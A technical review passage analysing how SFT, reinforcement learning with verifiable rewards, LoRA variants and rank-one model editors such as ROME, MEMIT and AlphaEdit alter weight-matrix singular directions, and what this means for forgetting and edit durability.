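The last three rows allow a fairer comparison because the runs start from the same model. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and RAFT trains a model on its own best-scoring answers. An SFT update about as small as RAFT's changes the singular values almost as little. This suggests that update size explains most of the difference in spectral drift, but it doesn't show whether size also explains the difference in rotation. DPO and a similar method, SimPO, also produced little rotation when Zhu and colleagues tested them. Both can train on fixed pairs of answers, so little rotation is not specific to training a model on its own answers.

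In the third setting, Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base that did about equally well on mathematics. SFT again rotated the weights more, but its update also seems to have been larger, despite the similar performance. SFT left 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while RLVR left 68.3% unchanged.

Qi and colleagues seem to find the opposite for this pair. They report update sizes of 8.4% and 8.3%, and a cosine of 0.98 between the parts of the two updates that mix singular directions. They conclude that the choice of algorithm hardly matters when data and compute are matched. But they subtracted Qwen3-14B, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point. Subtracting the wrong model would add the same large offset to both updates and make them look alike.

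Another case supports this explanation. The two papers also give different starting models for a web-research agent, Qwen3-8B in one and its base version in the other, and Qi and colleagues again get an update of about 8%. Their other reinforcement-learning runs from base models changed W by only 0.1–0.5%. If the offset is the cause, the reported figures imply that the two 14B models differ by roughly 1.6% of W's norm. With an RLVR update of at most 0.5%, the SFT update would be at least twice as large as the RLVR update.

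Zhu and colleagues write that SFT distorts the singular values, whereas Qi and colleagues find a cosine above 0.9999 between the lists of singular values before and after every kind of training. Both can be right, because multiplying every singular value by 1.09 changes each by 9% but leaves the cosine at exactly 1. Qi and colleagues did find a nearly uniform change of scale in the largest SFT updates. Such a change is largest in absolute terms along the leading directions, but it is nearly the same percentage in every direction.

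### Where individual weights change

Zhu and colleagues also recorded which entries of W changed, a measure that is less sensitive to the size of ΔW. They compared five RLVR models trained from the same 1.5B model on different data with different algorithms. For each pair, they computed the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both models divided by the number that changed in at least one. The overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for the seven matrices of one layer, whereas independent changes would give 0.37 to 0.47. The changed weights formed stripes, along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix.

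To relate these positions to the leading directions, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt W from its top k singular components and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights closest to zero.

Rounding could produce much of this pattern. A large weight needs a larger change before its stored bf16 value moves, and all five runs started from the same weights, so visible changes would fall in similar positions even if the true updates were unrelated. Principal weights also tend to be large. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were small in W, the overlap with RLVR changes fell further, as expected if rounding were responsible. They reply that the training software keeps its running totals in higher precision, so rounding can't be the sole cause of the sparsity, but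 the masks still come from the rounded weights.

Principal weights also differ from leading directions. The rank-one version of the two-by-two matrix W has entries of 1.5 in its first row and 4.5 in its second, so the second row holds the principal weights. Suppose training adds 0.1 to both entries of the first row. The update changes no principal weight, but its input direction is (1, 1)/√2, which is also the leading input direction of W.

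The same comparison is even less informative for SFT, which changed 81–99% of the stored weights in these models. A mask that covers nearly all the weights will overlap with any chosen set at close to the chance rate.

To test whether the model's geometry causes the pattern, Zhu and colleagues changed the coordinates inside two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the layers compute. They multiplied the attention value and output matrices by the same rotation R, which cancels because RRᵀ is the identity, and in one layer they also reordered the attention heads. After RLVR, the overlap between the updates and those from an ordinary run fell to chance level in these two layers and stayed high in the other layers.

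This result shows that the positions depend on the coordinates, but not that updates avoid the leading directions of W. The rotation leaves every singular value unchanged and rotates the singular vectors with the matrix. Under plain gradient descent, the update to a rotated matrix would be ΔWR instead of ΔW, with the same share of energy in the leading directions. But the rotation would mix the update's entries, so the overlap of positions would collapse anyway. Adam depends on the choice of coordinates, so the real runs could differ in other ways. It would be more informative to measure the share of energy in the leading directions with and without the rotation.

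Training only selected weights is a better test of which weights RLVR needs. Zhu and colleagues trained either the principal half of the 1.5B model's linear weights or the other half. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.8% for the principal half, 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for full training. After 500 steps, the gap between the halves was still 1.5 points. The principal weights therefore seem less useful for RLVR, but the difference is modest, and the model can still learn when only those weights are trained.

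### Energy in the leading directions

Yang and colleagues measured the directions of the updates at individual training steps, rather than the positions of the changes in the final update. They trained with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt. At each step, they computed the update's overlap with the top k input or output directions of W and subtracted the overlap expected by chance.

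On average, 93.8% of the update's energy lay outside both sets of leading directions in Qwen3-8B, and 97.7% in GLM4-9B. Yang and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with earlier reports that reinforcement learning avoids the leading directions. Whether the figures support that depends on k, the number of leading directions counted on each side. Their own training method protects eight on each side. With k = 8, an undirected update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have 99.6% of its energy outside, so the Qwen figure would be evidence that RLVR favours the leading directions. For a matrix of that shape, 93.8% indicates avoidance only if k is above about 130, where chance alone would put more than 6.2% of the energy in the leading directions.

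The overlap also rises well above chance in bursts that the averages don't show. In the runs that Yang and colleagues show, repeated or sustained bursts often preceded a fall in validation accuracy. To test for a causal link, they took the update of Qwen3-8B after 150 steps of training on a tool-use task. They enlarged the part that overlaps the leading directions and shrank the rest to keep the norm of each layer's update constant. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap grew, and rose when they removed the overlapping part. Enlarging the part of the update in a random subspace did much less harm.

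Unlike the rotation measurements, this experiment controls for the size of ΔW, but not for how much the layer's output changes. The leading input directions of W partly coincide with high-variance directions of the activations, so moving energy into them probably changes the output more than moving the same energy into random directions. Matching the change in output would show whether the singular values of W matter apart from this effect.

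Yang and colleagues then trained GLM4-9B on mathematics with low-rank updates that could not change the top eight input and output directions. It scored 74.6% on the benchmark MATH500, compared with 72.3% for ordinary LoRA and 66.5% before training. When they confined the updates to the leading directions, the score fell to 62.6%. Confining them to a random subspace gave 66.5%, the same as before training, so updating only the leading directions harmed the model as well as leaving it little room to learn. In Qwen3-8B, protecting eight directions worked better than protecting fewer or more. RLVR therefore seems to work well when updates avoid the few strongest directions, but not when they must avoid a large block of them.

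### Where the useful part of an RLVR update lies

Zhang and colleagues place the useful part of an RLVR update inside the "spectral space" of the base model, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. When merging models, they project updates onto singular directions of W, and they tested the same projection on single models. For the 1.5B model DeepScaleR, keeping 1% of the rank preserved nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 31.7% before reinforcement learning, 40.3% after it and 40.2% with the projected update. A 7B model that had started from a plain base model needed 30% of the rank to preserve as much.

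What this implies depends on which directions of W the method keeps, and the paper describes this in two ways. The algorithm computes only the top k directions, but the definition of the spectral space includes all of them. The reported storage fits the definition, since the compressed update for DeepScaleR has 9 million numbers and connecting only the top 1% of directions in each matrix would take fewer than 50,000.

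If the projection uses all the singular directions, it changes nothing in a square matrix. In a rectangular one, it removes only the part of the update in input or output directions that W doesn't use. The method's success in merging models would then be compatible with updates avoiding the leading directions, so it would not count against premise 4.

Qi and colleagues tested the same boundary by splitting each update ΔW into three parts and adding each part separately to the starting model. If U and V hold all the singular vectors of the original weights W, the diagonal entries of UᵀΔWV rescale W's existing singular values, and the off-diagonal entries connect input directions to new output directions. The third part is the remainder, which lies outside W's singular directions.

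For DeepScaleR, the outside part alone scored 51.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, almost the same as the full update's 51.8%, while the connecting part alone scored 43.8%. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' result, but the full update had gained only 2.6 points over its starting model, so there was little improvement to attribute to either part. A longer reinforcement-learning run from the same starting model gained 12 points, and each part alone kept most of that gain. The two parts of an RLVR update therefore seem to be partly redundant, so even if one part is sufficient, the other may still be useful.

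Rescaling mattered least. Without the diagonal, the model scored within 4.3 points of the full version in 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped. The exception was a 1.5B model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points and produced long loops of text questioning its own output. But the diagonal covers both strong and weak directions, so this experiment doesn't show whether the useful changes lie in the leading ones.

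### SFT and RLVR from the same starting point

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after SFT, so a difference between the two updates could come from their order. Qi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the connecting parts of the two updates in 12 such sequences. The cosines were all close to zero, but six were more negative than chance would predict, which suggests that RLVR slightly reverses some of what SFT did.

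When SFT and RLVR started separately from the same base model, their updates were weakly aligned, with cosines from 0.009 to 0.146, excluding the doubtful 14B pair. Pairs of reinforcement-learning runs had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.037. If the two methods worked in separate regions of weight space, we would expect two RLVR updates to resemble each other more than either resembles an SFT update. These comparisons mix different data and training lengths, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms.

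Liu and colleagues isolated the cause of a related difference by changing one part of the training at a time. They trained LoRA adapters on given answers, then on the model's own correct answers, then on its own answers weighted by each answer's score minus the average score for its prompt, and finally with full GRPO. When they began subtracting the average, energy became concentrated in the way typical of reinforcement learning, and the adapter's own directions rotated faster at low learning rates.

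Subtracting the mean score r̄ removes whatever the gradients from a prompt's answers have in common. If answer i has score rᵢ and contributes a gradient C + Dᵢ, the weights rᵢ − r̄ sum to zero, so C cancels and only the differences Dᵢ remain. These results concern the directions of ΔW. Repeating the experiment while measuring their overlap with the leading directions of W would test the first gate, under which the difference comes from the limit on KL divergence rather than from the subtraction.

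### Removing the leading part of an SFT update

If SFT does change the leading directions, one can ask whether it needs to. Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took finished SFT models and undid the part of ΔW that acts on the leading input directions of W. The new weights are

W + ΔW(I − VₖVₖᵀ)

where Vₖ contains the fewest leading input directions that hold half of W's energy. This needs no data or further training.

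For Qwen2.5-7B after SFT on mathematics, the edit raised average scores by 2.9 points on mathematics and 2.3 points on other tasks. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the gains were 2.4 and 1.5 points. The choice of directions seems to matter, at least for the mathematics gains, because shrinking the whole update, which could explain Timber's results, did not reproduce them. Moving the whole model partway back towards its starting weights raised the first model's scores by 0.8 points on mathematics and 2.2 points on other tasks, and slightly lowered both scores for the second.

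So SFT can put changes in the leading directions that don't help even with the task it trains on. This gives premise 4 some support, but two other results limit it. First, undoing the update along the weakest input directions instead also restored much of the performance on other tasks, though it barely improved mathematics. Second, undoing the leading part of the update left most of the worst damage in place. SFT on mathematics cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score for following instructions from 81.9 to 29.1, and the edit raised it only to 36.8, so most of that loss must come from changes elsewhere or from their interaction.

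### Adapters that start in leading or minor directions

Two variants of LoRA are based on opposite assumptions about which directions to train. PiSSA initializes the adapter from the leading singular components of W and freezes the rest, whereas MiLoRA initializes it from the smallest components. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of SFT results, PiSSA learned faster and performed better than standard LoRA, while MiLoRA forgot less than PiSSA.

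The starting point affects the size of the steps as well as their direction. Suppose the adapter begins as BA = UᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ, with the singular values split evenly between the two factors. One small step of gradient descent then changes the product by

−η(GVᵣΣᵣVᵣᵀ + UᵣΣᵣUᵣᵀG)

The first term keeps the part of the gradient G that acts on the chosen input directions, and the second keeps the part whose output lies along the chosen output directions. Both are multiplied by the singular values. In the two-by-two matrix, PiSSA would start from the piece of strength 6.7 and MiLoRA from the piece of strength 2.2. With gradients of equal size and the same learning rate, PiSSA would therefore take steps three times as large.

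This complicates the evidence from reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with PiSSA and with standard LoRA at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear gain over standard LoRA and often collapsed earlier at the higher learning rates. They attribute the collapse to updates in the leading directions, but steps that are too large would also cause collapse.

Liu and colleagues describe other researchers' finding that both PiSSA and MiLoRA can become unstable under RLVR. Those researchers attribute the instability to the singular values in the starting factors and avoid it by using an orthonormal initialization. Because MiLoRA starts from the minor singular directions, the leading directions are probably not the whole problem.

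Starting an adapter in the minor directions of W doesn't keep it there either. *SDC-LoRA*, another method that Liu and colleagues discuss, reports that updates can drift towards the leading directions of W even from MiLoRA's start, and that weakening the gradient along those directions reduces forgetting. A plausible cause is that the gradient for A is built from the layer's input activations, so training pulls A towards their high-variance directions wherever it starts. To the extent that these coincide with the leading directions of W, the adapter will move towards those too. Keeping an update out of the leading directions therefore requires a constraint throughout training, like the one Yang and colleagues impose, or a correction afterwards.

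## Rank-one edits and what they disturb

Model editing calculates a weight update with a formula instead of a long training run. An editor picks a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, and solves for the change to a weight matrix W that makes the model give a different answer. The formula makes it possible to work out exactly how the choice of directions affects other inputs. Its dominant directions are the high-variance directions of the layer's input activations, and the singular vectors of W don't appear in it.

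### The smallest edit and the least disruptive edit

Suppose a layer receives the activation k when the model reads "Space Needle", and adding a vector r to the layer's output would change the answer. The edit must then satisfy ΔWk = r. This fixes the dot product of each row of ΔW with k, and the shortest row with a given dot product points along k. So the smallest edit, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

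ΔW = r kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This matrix has rank one, like the gradient from a single token. It changes the output for another input x by r(kᵀx)/‖k‖², which is zero if x is orthogonal to k. An edit along one direction is therefore enough to change one fact, but it also changes the output for every input that overlaps with k.

A different edit does less damage to those other inputs. Let C = E[xxᵀ] be the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs, which equals their covariance matrix if their average is zero. For a random input, the expected squared change in the output is

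E‖ΔWx‖² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

To minimise this, rescale the inputs to z = C^(−1/2)x, which makes them equally strong in every direction. In these coordinates the disturbance is just the squared size of the rescaled edit, so the first formula applies again, with C^(−1/2)k in place of k. Converting back to the original coordinates gives

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and an expected squared disturbance of ‖r‖²/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each component of k by the variance in that direction, so the edit relies much less on the high-variance directions.

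For example, let C = diag(100, 1), k = (3, 1) and ‖r‖ = 1. Both edits have the form r aᵀ with aᵀk = 1:

| Edit | a | Size of ΔW | Expected squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | (0.300, 0.100) | 0.32 | 9.01 |
| Least disruptive | (0.028, 0.917) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The second edit causes about a tenth of the disturbance but moves the weights about 2.9 times as far. For an edit of fixed size along one direction, the mean squared change in the outputs is proportional to the variance along that direction. Edits along high-variance directions therefore have the most effect per unit of weight change, and also the most side effects.

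A good direction for an edit is one along which k is large compared with the spread of ordinary inputs, so low variance alone is not enough. If an edit acts through a single direction with variance λ, and k has component c along it, the disturbance is λ/c² when ‖r‖ = 1. In the example, this is 11.1 for the first direction and 1 for the second. If the key were (30, 1), the disturbances would be 0.11 and 1, and the high-variance direction would be the better choice.

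An edit can also change particular outputs a lot even when its average effect is small. The second edit changes the output for (10, 0) by only 0.28, compared with 3 for the smallest edit. But it changes the output for (10, 1), which shares the key's small component, by 1.19, more than it changes the output for the edited input. Closely related facts may have activations like (10, 1).

### ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the second formula in Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To decide where to edit, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the most important states were those of the middle layers' feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. ROME treats the down projection of such a block as a memory that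 uses the incoming activation as a key to retrieve a value.

The key k in the formula is the activation at the subject's last token, averaged over random short texts placed before the subject. Gradient descent then finds an output v that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". The required change is r = v − Wk. C is estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text.

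To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original true answer. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In a test of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model, ROME succeeded every time, and the edits carried over to 96.4% of paraphrases. The correct answer was still more probable than the new one for 75.4% of the neighbouring prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements also succeeded every time, but reduced that figure to 40.4%.

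So a single edit disturbs little. Its effect is also limited, since changing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" doesn't change what the model says when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark. An edit may also be easy to detect, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME update can reveal the edited layer.

### Editing many facts

The same group followed ROME with MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Put the new keys in the columns of K₁, the required output changes in R, and the keys of knowledge to preserve in K₀. MEMIT minimises the sum of the squared errors on new and preserved knowledge, which gives

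ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In practice, K₀ comes from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, and K₀K₀ᵀ is C times the number of facts. For a single new fact, a standard identity for matrix inverses shows that MEMIT's edit has the same direction as ROME's but is s/(1 + s) times as large, where s = kᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. Giving the new fact more weight in the sum brings the edit closer in size to ROME's. As *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) explains, ROME must fit the new fact exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on it.

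*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in protecting old knowledge. It projects each edit onto the null space of K₀, the directions orthogonal to all the preserved keys, to keep the layer's output for those keys unchanged. Real activations have some variance in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as null when its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. Edits therefore stay in directions of very low variance, and the preserved outputs are only approximately unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the first direction gives a = (0, 1) and a disturbance of 1.00, close to the minimum of 0.92.

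Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequential batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded and the percentage of neighbouring prompts that the model still answered correctly.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Edits | 7.9 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Neighbours | 89.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 |
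| GPT-J 6B | Edits | 16.2 | 57.5 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | Neighbours | 83.1 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Edits | 22.2 | 54.6 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Neighbours | 78.5 | 52.7 | 60.5 | 66.4 |

CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that produces noise will score about 50% on both measures. ROME's scores therefore suggest broken models rather than half-successful editing. AlphaEdit did far better, but it still lowered Llama 3's score on neighbouring facts by about 22 points. Projecting edits away from a general sample of knowledge, as AlphaEdit does, gives little protection to the facts most similar to the edited one.

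Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures for all three models. (Their summary of ROME gives the smallest-edit formula, which omits the C⁻¹ that Meng and colleagues used.) But the edited models wrote incoherent text, even after Suresh and Hariharan replaced a faulty text-generation routine. They couldn't determine whether the released code or the editing itself was responsible. If the editing was responsible, the usual scores miss serious damage.

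AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success, but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2, which scored 48.9% and 45.3%. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each feed-forward block, which may rescale the edit in a way the formula doesn't account for. Phi-3 scored near chance even before editing, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

### How successive edits break a model

Disturbances would eventually add up even if every edit were ideal. For keys drawn from the same distribution as those used to compute C, the average of kᵀC⁻¹k is the number of input dimensions, which is 16,384 for GPT-J's down projections. A typical edit would then cause a squared disturbance of about ‖r‖²/16,384. If the disturbances from different edits are unrelated, 10,000 edits would total about 0.6‖r‖², so the layer's output for an average input would change by most of the amount needed to replace a fact.

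*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that a model edited one fact at a time first loses knowledge slowly and then collapses. With MEMIT, the collapse began after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered it did no such damage when it came first in the sequence, so accumulated change caused the collapse rather than that edit alone. ROME was more vulnerable to single destructive edits.

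*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. Each edit increases the matrix's norm, so the method that finds the next value v works at a larger scale and produces a larger edit. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under MEMIT, the norm of one GPT-J matrix rose from 106 to 5,590 after 2,000 edits and 20,947 after 10,000. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose less than sixfold, so a small fraction of the entries must account for most of the growth.

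AlphaEdit delays the collapse, though reports differ on how long:

- Fang and colleagues saw no loss of general ability on Llama 3 after 3,000 edits in batches of 100.
- With the same batch size, Zhang and colleagues saw Llama 3 collapse completely after 8,000 edits.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found sharp declines after 2,000 edits on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.

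The last group made one edit per step in their main experiments, so 2,000 edits required 2,000 separate updates, while 8,000 edits made in batches required only 80. The larger number of updates probably explains much of the difference.

Suresh and Hariharan put the limit at around 5,000 edits, but this figure is less certain. All four of their models scored at chance level (48–49%) on CounterFact at that point, yet GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000. They leave open whether the recovery is real or caused by a flaw in the evaluation. The decline in Llama 3 8B is more convincing because it shows up on several tests. After about 5,000 edits, the model became much worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that only sound unsafe, and after 10,000, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1.

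### Making a sequence equivalent to a batch

MEMIT can handle thousands of facts when it edits them all together, so the collapse must come from the way successive edits combine. Liu and colleagues traced it to standard MEMIT ignoring earlier edits when it calculates a new one, so nothing stops the new edit from disturbing them. In the worst case, the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. Methods that add the earlier keys to the preserved knowledge, as AlphaEdit does, reduce this to logarithmic growth.

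Their own method removes the growth by keeping two running totals:

A = K₀K₀ᵀ + k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

B = r₁k₁ᵀ + r₂k₂ᵀ + …

This leaves out the weights that balance new against old knowledge. Each r is the change required relative to the original matrix W₀, not the current one. After any number of edits, W₀ + BA⁻¹ equals the matrix that a single batch edit of all the facts would give. Measuring r against W₀ should also break the feedback loop, since earlier edits can no longer inflate later ones.

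The growth limits assume that keys and required changes stay bounded in size, which fails once a model starts to collapse. The equivalence is exact only if edits to one layer don't affect the keys of the next. The approach still worked well in practice when Liu and colleagues made 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B. At the end, 91.3% of the CounterFact edits succeeded. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000, while the norm of the most affected matrix grew from 170 to 212.

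However, only 49% of the edits carried over to paraphrases, and locality, the share of unrelated prompts on which the model keeps its original output, was 8.8%. Locality had already fallen to 11.3% after 1,000 edits. Taken at face value, these figures mean the edits changed the answers to most neighbouring prompts while leaving the general benchmarks almost intact, so stable benchmark scores are not evidence that edits are precise. Locality was higher, at 37.2%, on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset whose unrelated questions are less similar to the edited facts.

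Other methods have been tested on far more edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, a method that rescales each value vector showed no clear degradation over about 20,000 single edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, held up over 500,000 edits on one dataset and 2 million on another, whereas the performance of several older editors was already near zero at about 20,000. A matrix with 16,384 inputs can't satisfy more than 16,384 independent requirements exactly, so at that scale the facts must share directions and the edits can only be approximate.

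### Collapse and the leading directions of the weights

Zhang and colleagues propose that sequential editing fails because it corrupts the leading singular directions of W. This differs from a claim about high-variance activations. Their three pieces of evidence come from the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3 8B.

First, they rebuilt each matrix using only its strongest directions. Directions that made up 5% of the sum of the singular values (which they call energy, although they don't square the values) preserved 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tasks. Most of these tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would also preserve much of the score.

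Second, they added random changes of equal norm to different groups of input directions. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while those to the weakest had little effect. Like Yang and colleagues' test of RLVR updates, this experiment controls for the size of the weight change but not for the change in the layer's output, which depends on C, not W.

Third, they tracked the leading directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. By the last round, the leading singular vectors were almost orthogonal to the original ones. Performance fell rapidly after round 10, but the leading subspace as a whole changed sharply only after about round 15, so the timing doesn't fit well with the rotation causing the decline. The size of the updates could also explain the rotation. Once an update is much larger than W, as in the GPT-J matrix, its strongest directions become the leading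 directions of the edited matrix, even if the update has no component along the original ones.

The best support for the claim comes from an intervention by Zhang and colleagues called REVIVE, which deletes the part of each edit that involves a leading input or output direction of W. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3, REVIVE raised MEMIT's success from 62.3% to 95.6% on CounterFact and from 0.1% to 83.5% on ZsRE. Models edited with REVIVE kept 86% of their general performance on average. The norm of the GPT-J matrix reached 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 without it.

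This supports premise 4, that changes in the dominant directions disturb other abilities. But REVIVE also makes every edit smaller, which weakens the feedback loop. A control that removes an equally large part of each edit in random directions would show how much depends on the dominant directions themselves.

### Survival after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, which may undo the edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor and training method. Besides MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the editors included MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits. The table shows the success rate in percent for 1,000 ZsRE edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

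| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 68.3 | – | 49.8 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 66.6 | – | 48.9 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
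| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEND | 71.2 | – | 53.0 | – |

After DoRA fine-tuning, MEMIT kept 58–90% of its earlier success rate, AlphaEdit 55–82% and MEND 73–75%. The effects of full fine-tuning varied much more, from no loss on GPT-J to near-complete erasure. AlphaEdit's 24.7% on GPT-2 XL is close to the 22% that Fang and colleagues measured for the unedited model. Larger sets of edits were usually less durable. With 10,000 edits on GPT-J, LoRA reduced MEMIT's success rate from 96.6% to 66.5% and AlphaEdit's from 89.8% to 50.0%.

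Cheng and colleagues also report that 25% of individual successful edits later failed in that last AlphaEdit case. This is hard to reconcile with a fall of 40 points, so the two measures must count success differently.

These results don't support the idea that edits last longer in low-variance directions. AlphaEdit confines edits to these directions more strictly than MEMIT does, but its edits were no more durable overall. The comparison is an imperfect test because MEMIT's formula also favours low-variance directions and the two editors had different initial success rates.

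Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space because the training loss doesn't penalize changes there. But plain gradient descent barely changes the weights in a direction where the training activations have almost no component. Adam is less restricted, so their explanation may still be partly right. Another possibility is that fine-tuning shifts the key by changing earlier layers. If k moved from (3, 1) to (3, 0.5) in the two-dimensional example, the smallest edit would still produce 95% of the required change, but the least disruptive edit would produce only 54%. More precise edits could then be less durable, unless keys also drift less along low-variance directions.

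Edited facts are also less durable than facts from pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 50 false facts into GPT-2 XL and then trained it on web text, true facts, film-review classification or instructions. The model kept about 80% of a separate set of facts it already knew, whichever task followed, but generally kept a smaller share of the edited facts. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst on every task except training on true facts, where ROME edits survived best, perhaps because the training text had the same format as the edits. On the other three tasks, edits made with MALMEN, which like MEND uses a second network, came closest to the durability of pretrained facts. Part of the gap may arise because the inserted facts were false and competed with what else the model knew about the subject.

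Freezing the edited layer helped edited facts survive later training. When Wen and Zhang trained only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. When they trained only five layers, survival was lowest if those layers were centred on the edited one.

Cheng and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2, then trained the model further. They report edit success of 90.6% after training all layers, 57.8% after training only the edited layers, and 60.3% after training only the others. The 90.6% is doubtful because their main results list the same figure for GPT-2 XL and give 52–57% for Llama 2 after LoRA or DoRA. If the lower figures are right, training all layers erases at least as much as training some of them. The 60.3% would still conflict with Wen and Zhang's results, unless the effect depends on which of the other layers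 are trained. It could, because training layers before the edit can shift its key, while training only later layers leaves the key and the edit intact.

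## When an update adds new leading directions and causes forgetting

The leading directions of a fine-tuned matrix, W + ΔW, are its leading singular vectors. A long series of edits can leave a matrix with leading directions almost orthogonal to its original ones. LoRA can add such directions, called intruder dimensions, in a single training run. Shuttleworth and colleagues argue that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning.

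### Finding intruder dimensions

To look for intruders, Shuttleworth and colleagues compute the SVD of a matrix before and after fine-tuning. They take the strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten, and compare each with every output direction of the original. A direction y is an intruder if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where x₁, x₂, … are the original output directions and ε is a cutoff such as 0.5.

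A vector can be nearly orthogonal to every axis in a complete set. Its squared cosines with the axes only have to add up to 1, so in 4,096 dimensions every cosine can be as small as 1/64. An intruder can therefore be a new mixture of many old directions.

For the same reason, the test can count a vector as an intruder when little has changed. If five directions of W have nearly equal strengths, a tiny update can rotate them into one another. A vector that mixes all five equally has a cosine of 0.45 with each, which is below the cutoff. *VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each vector with a subspace. It takes the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of W's energy, and calls a vector an intruder only if almost none of it lies in the subspace they span. *VeFA* instead criticizes the cosine test because renumbering a network's hidden units changes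 the cosines but not what the network computes. This matters less in practice because fine-tuning doesn't renumber units, and renumbering a layer's outputs would usually move the subspace *VeFA* uses too.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LLaMA2-7B with LoRA ranks up to 256, and in the much smaller RoBERTa-base with ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their top ten singular vectors, and the same was true of a LLaMA2-7B adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics. Full fine-tuning on code was an exception, producing about as many intruders as LoRA when the count included all the singular vectors instead of the top ten.

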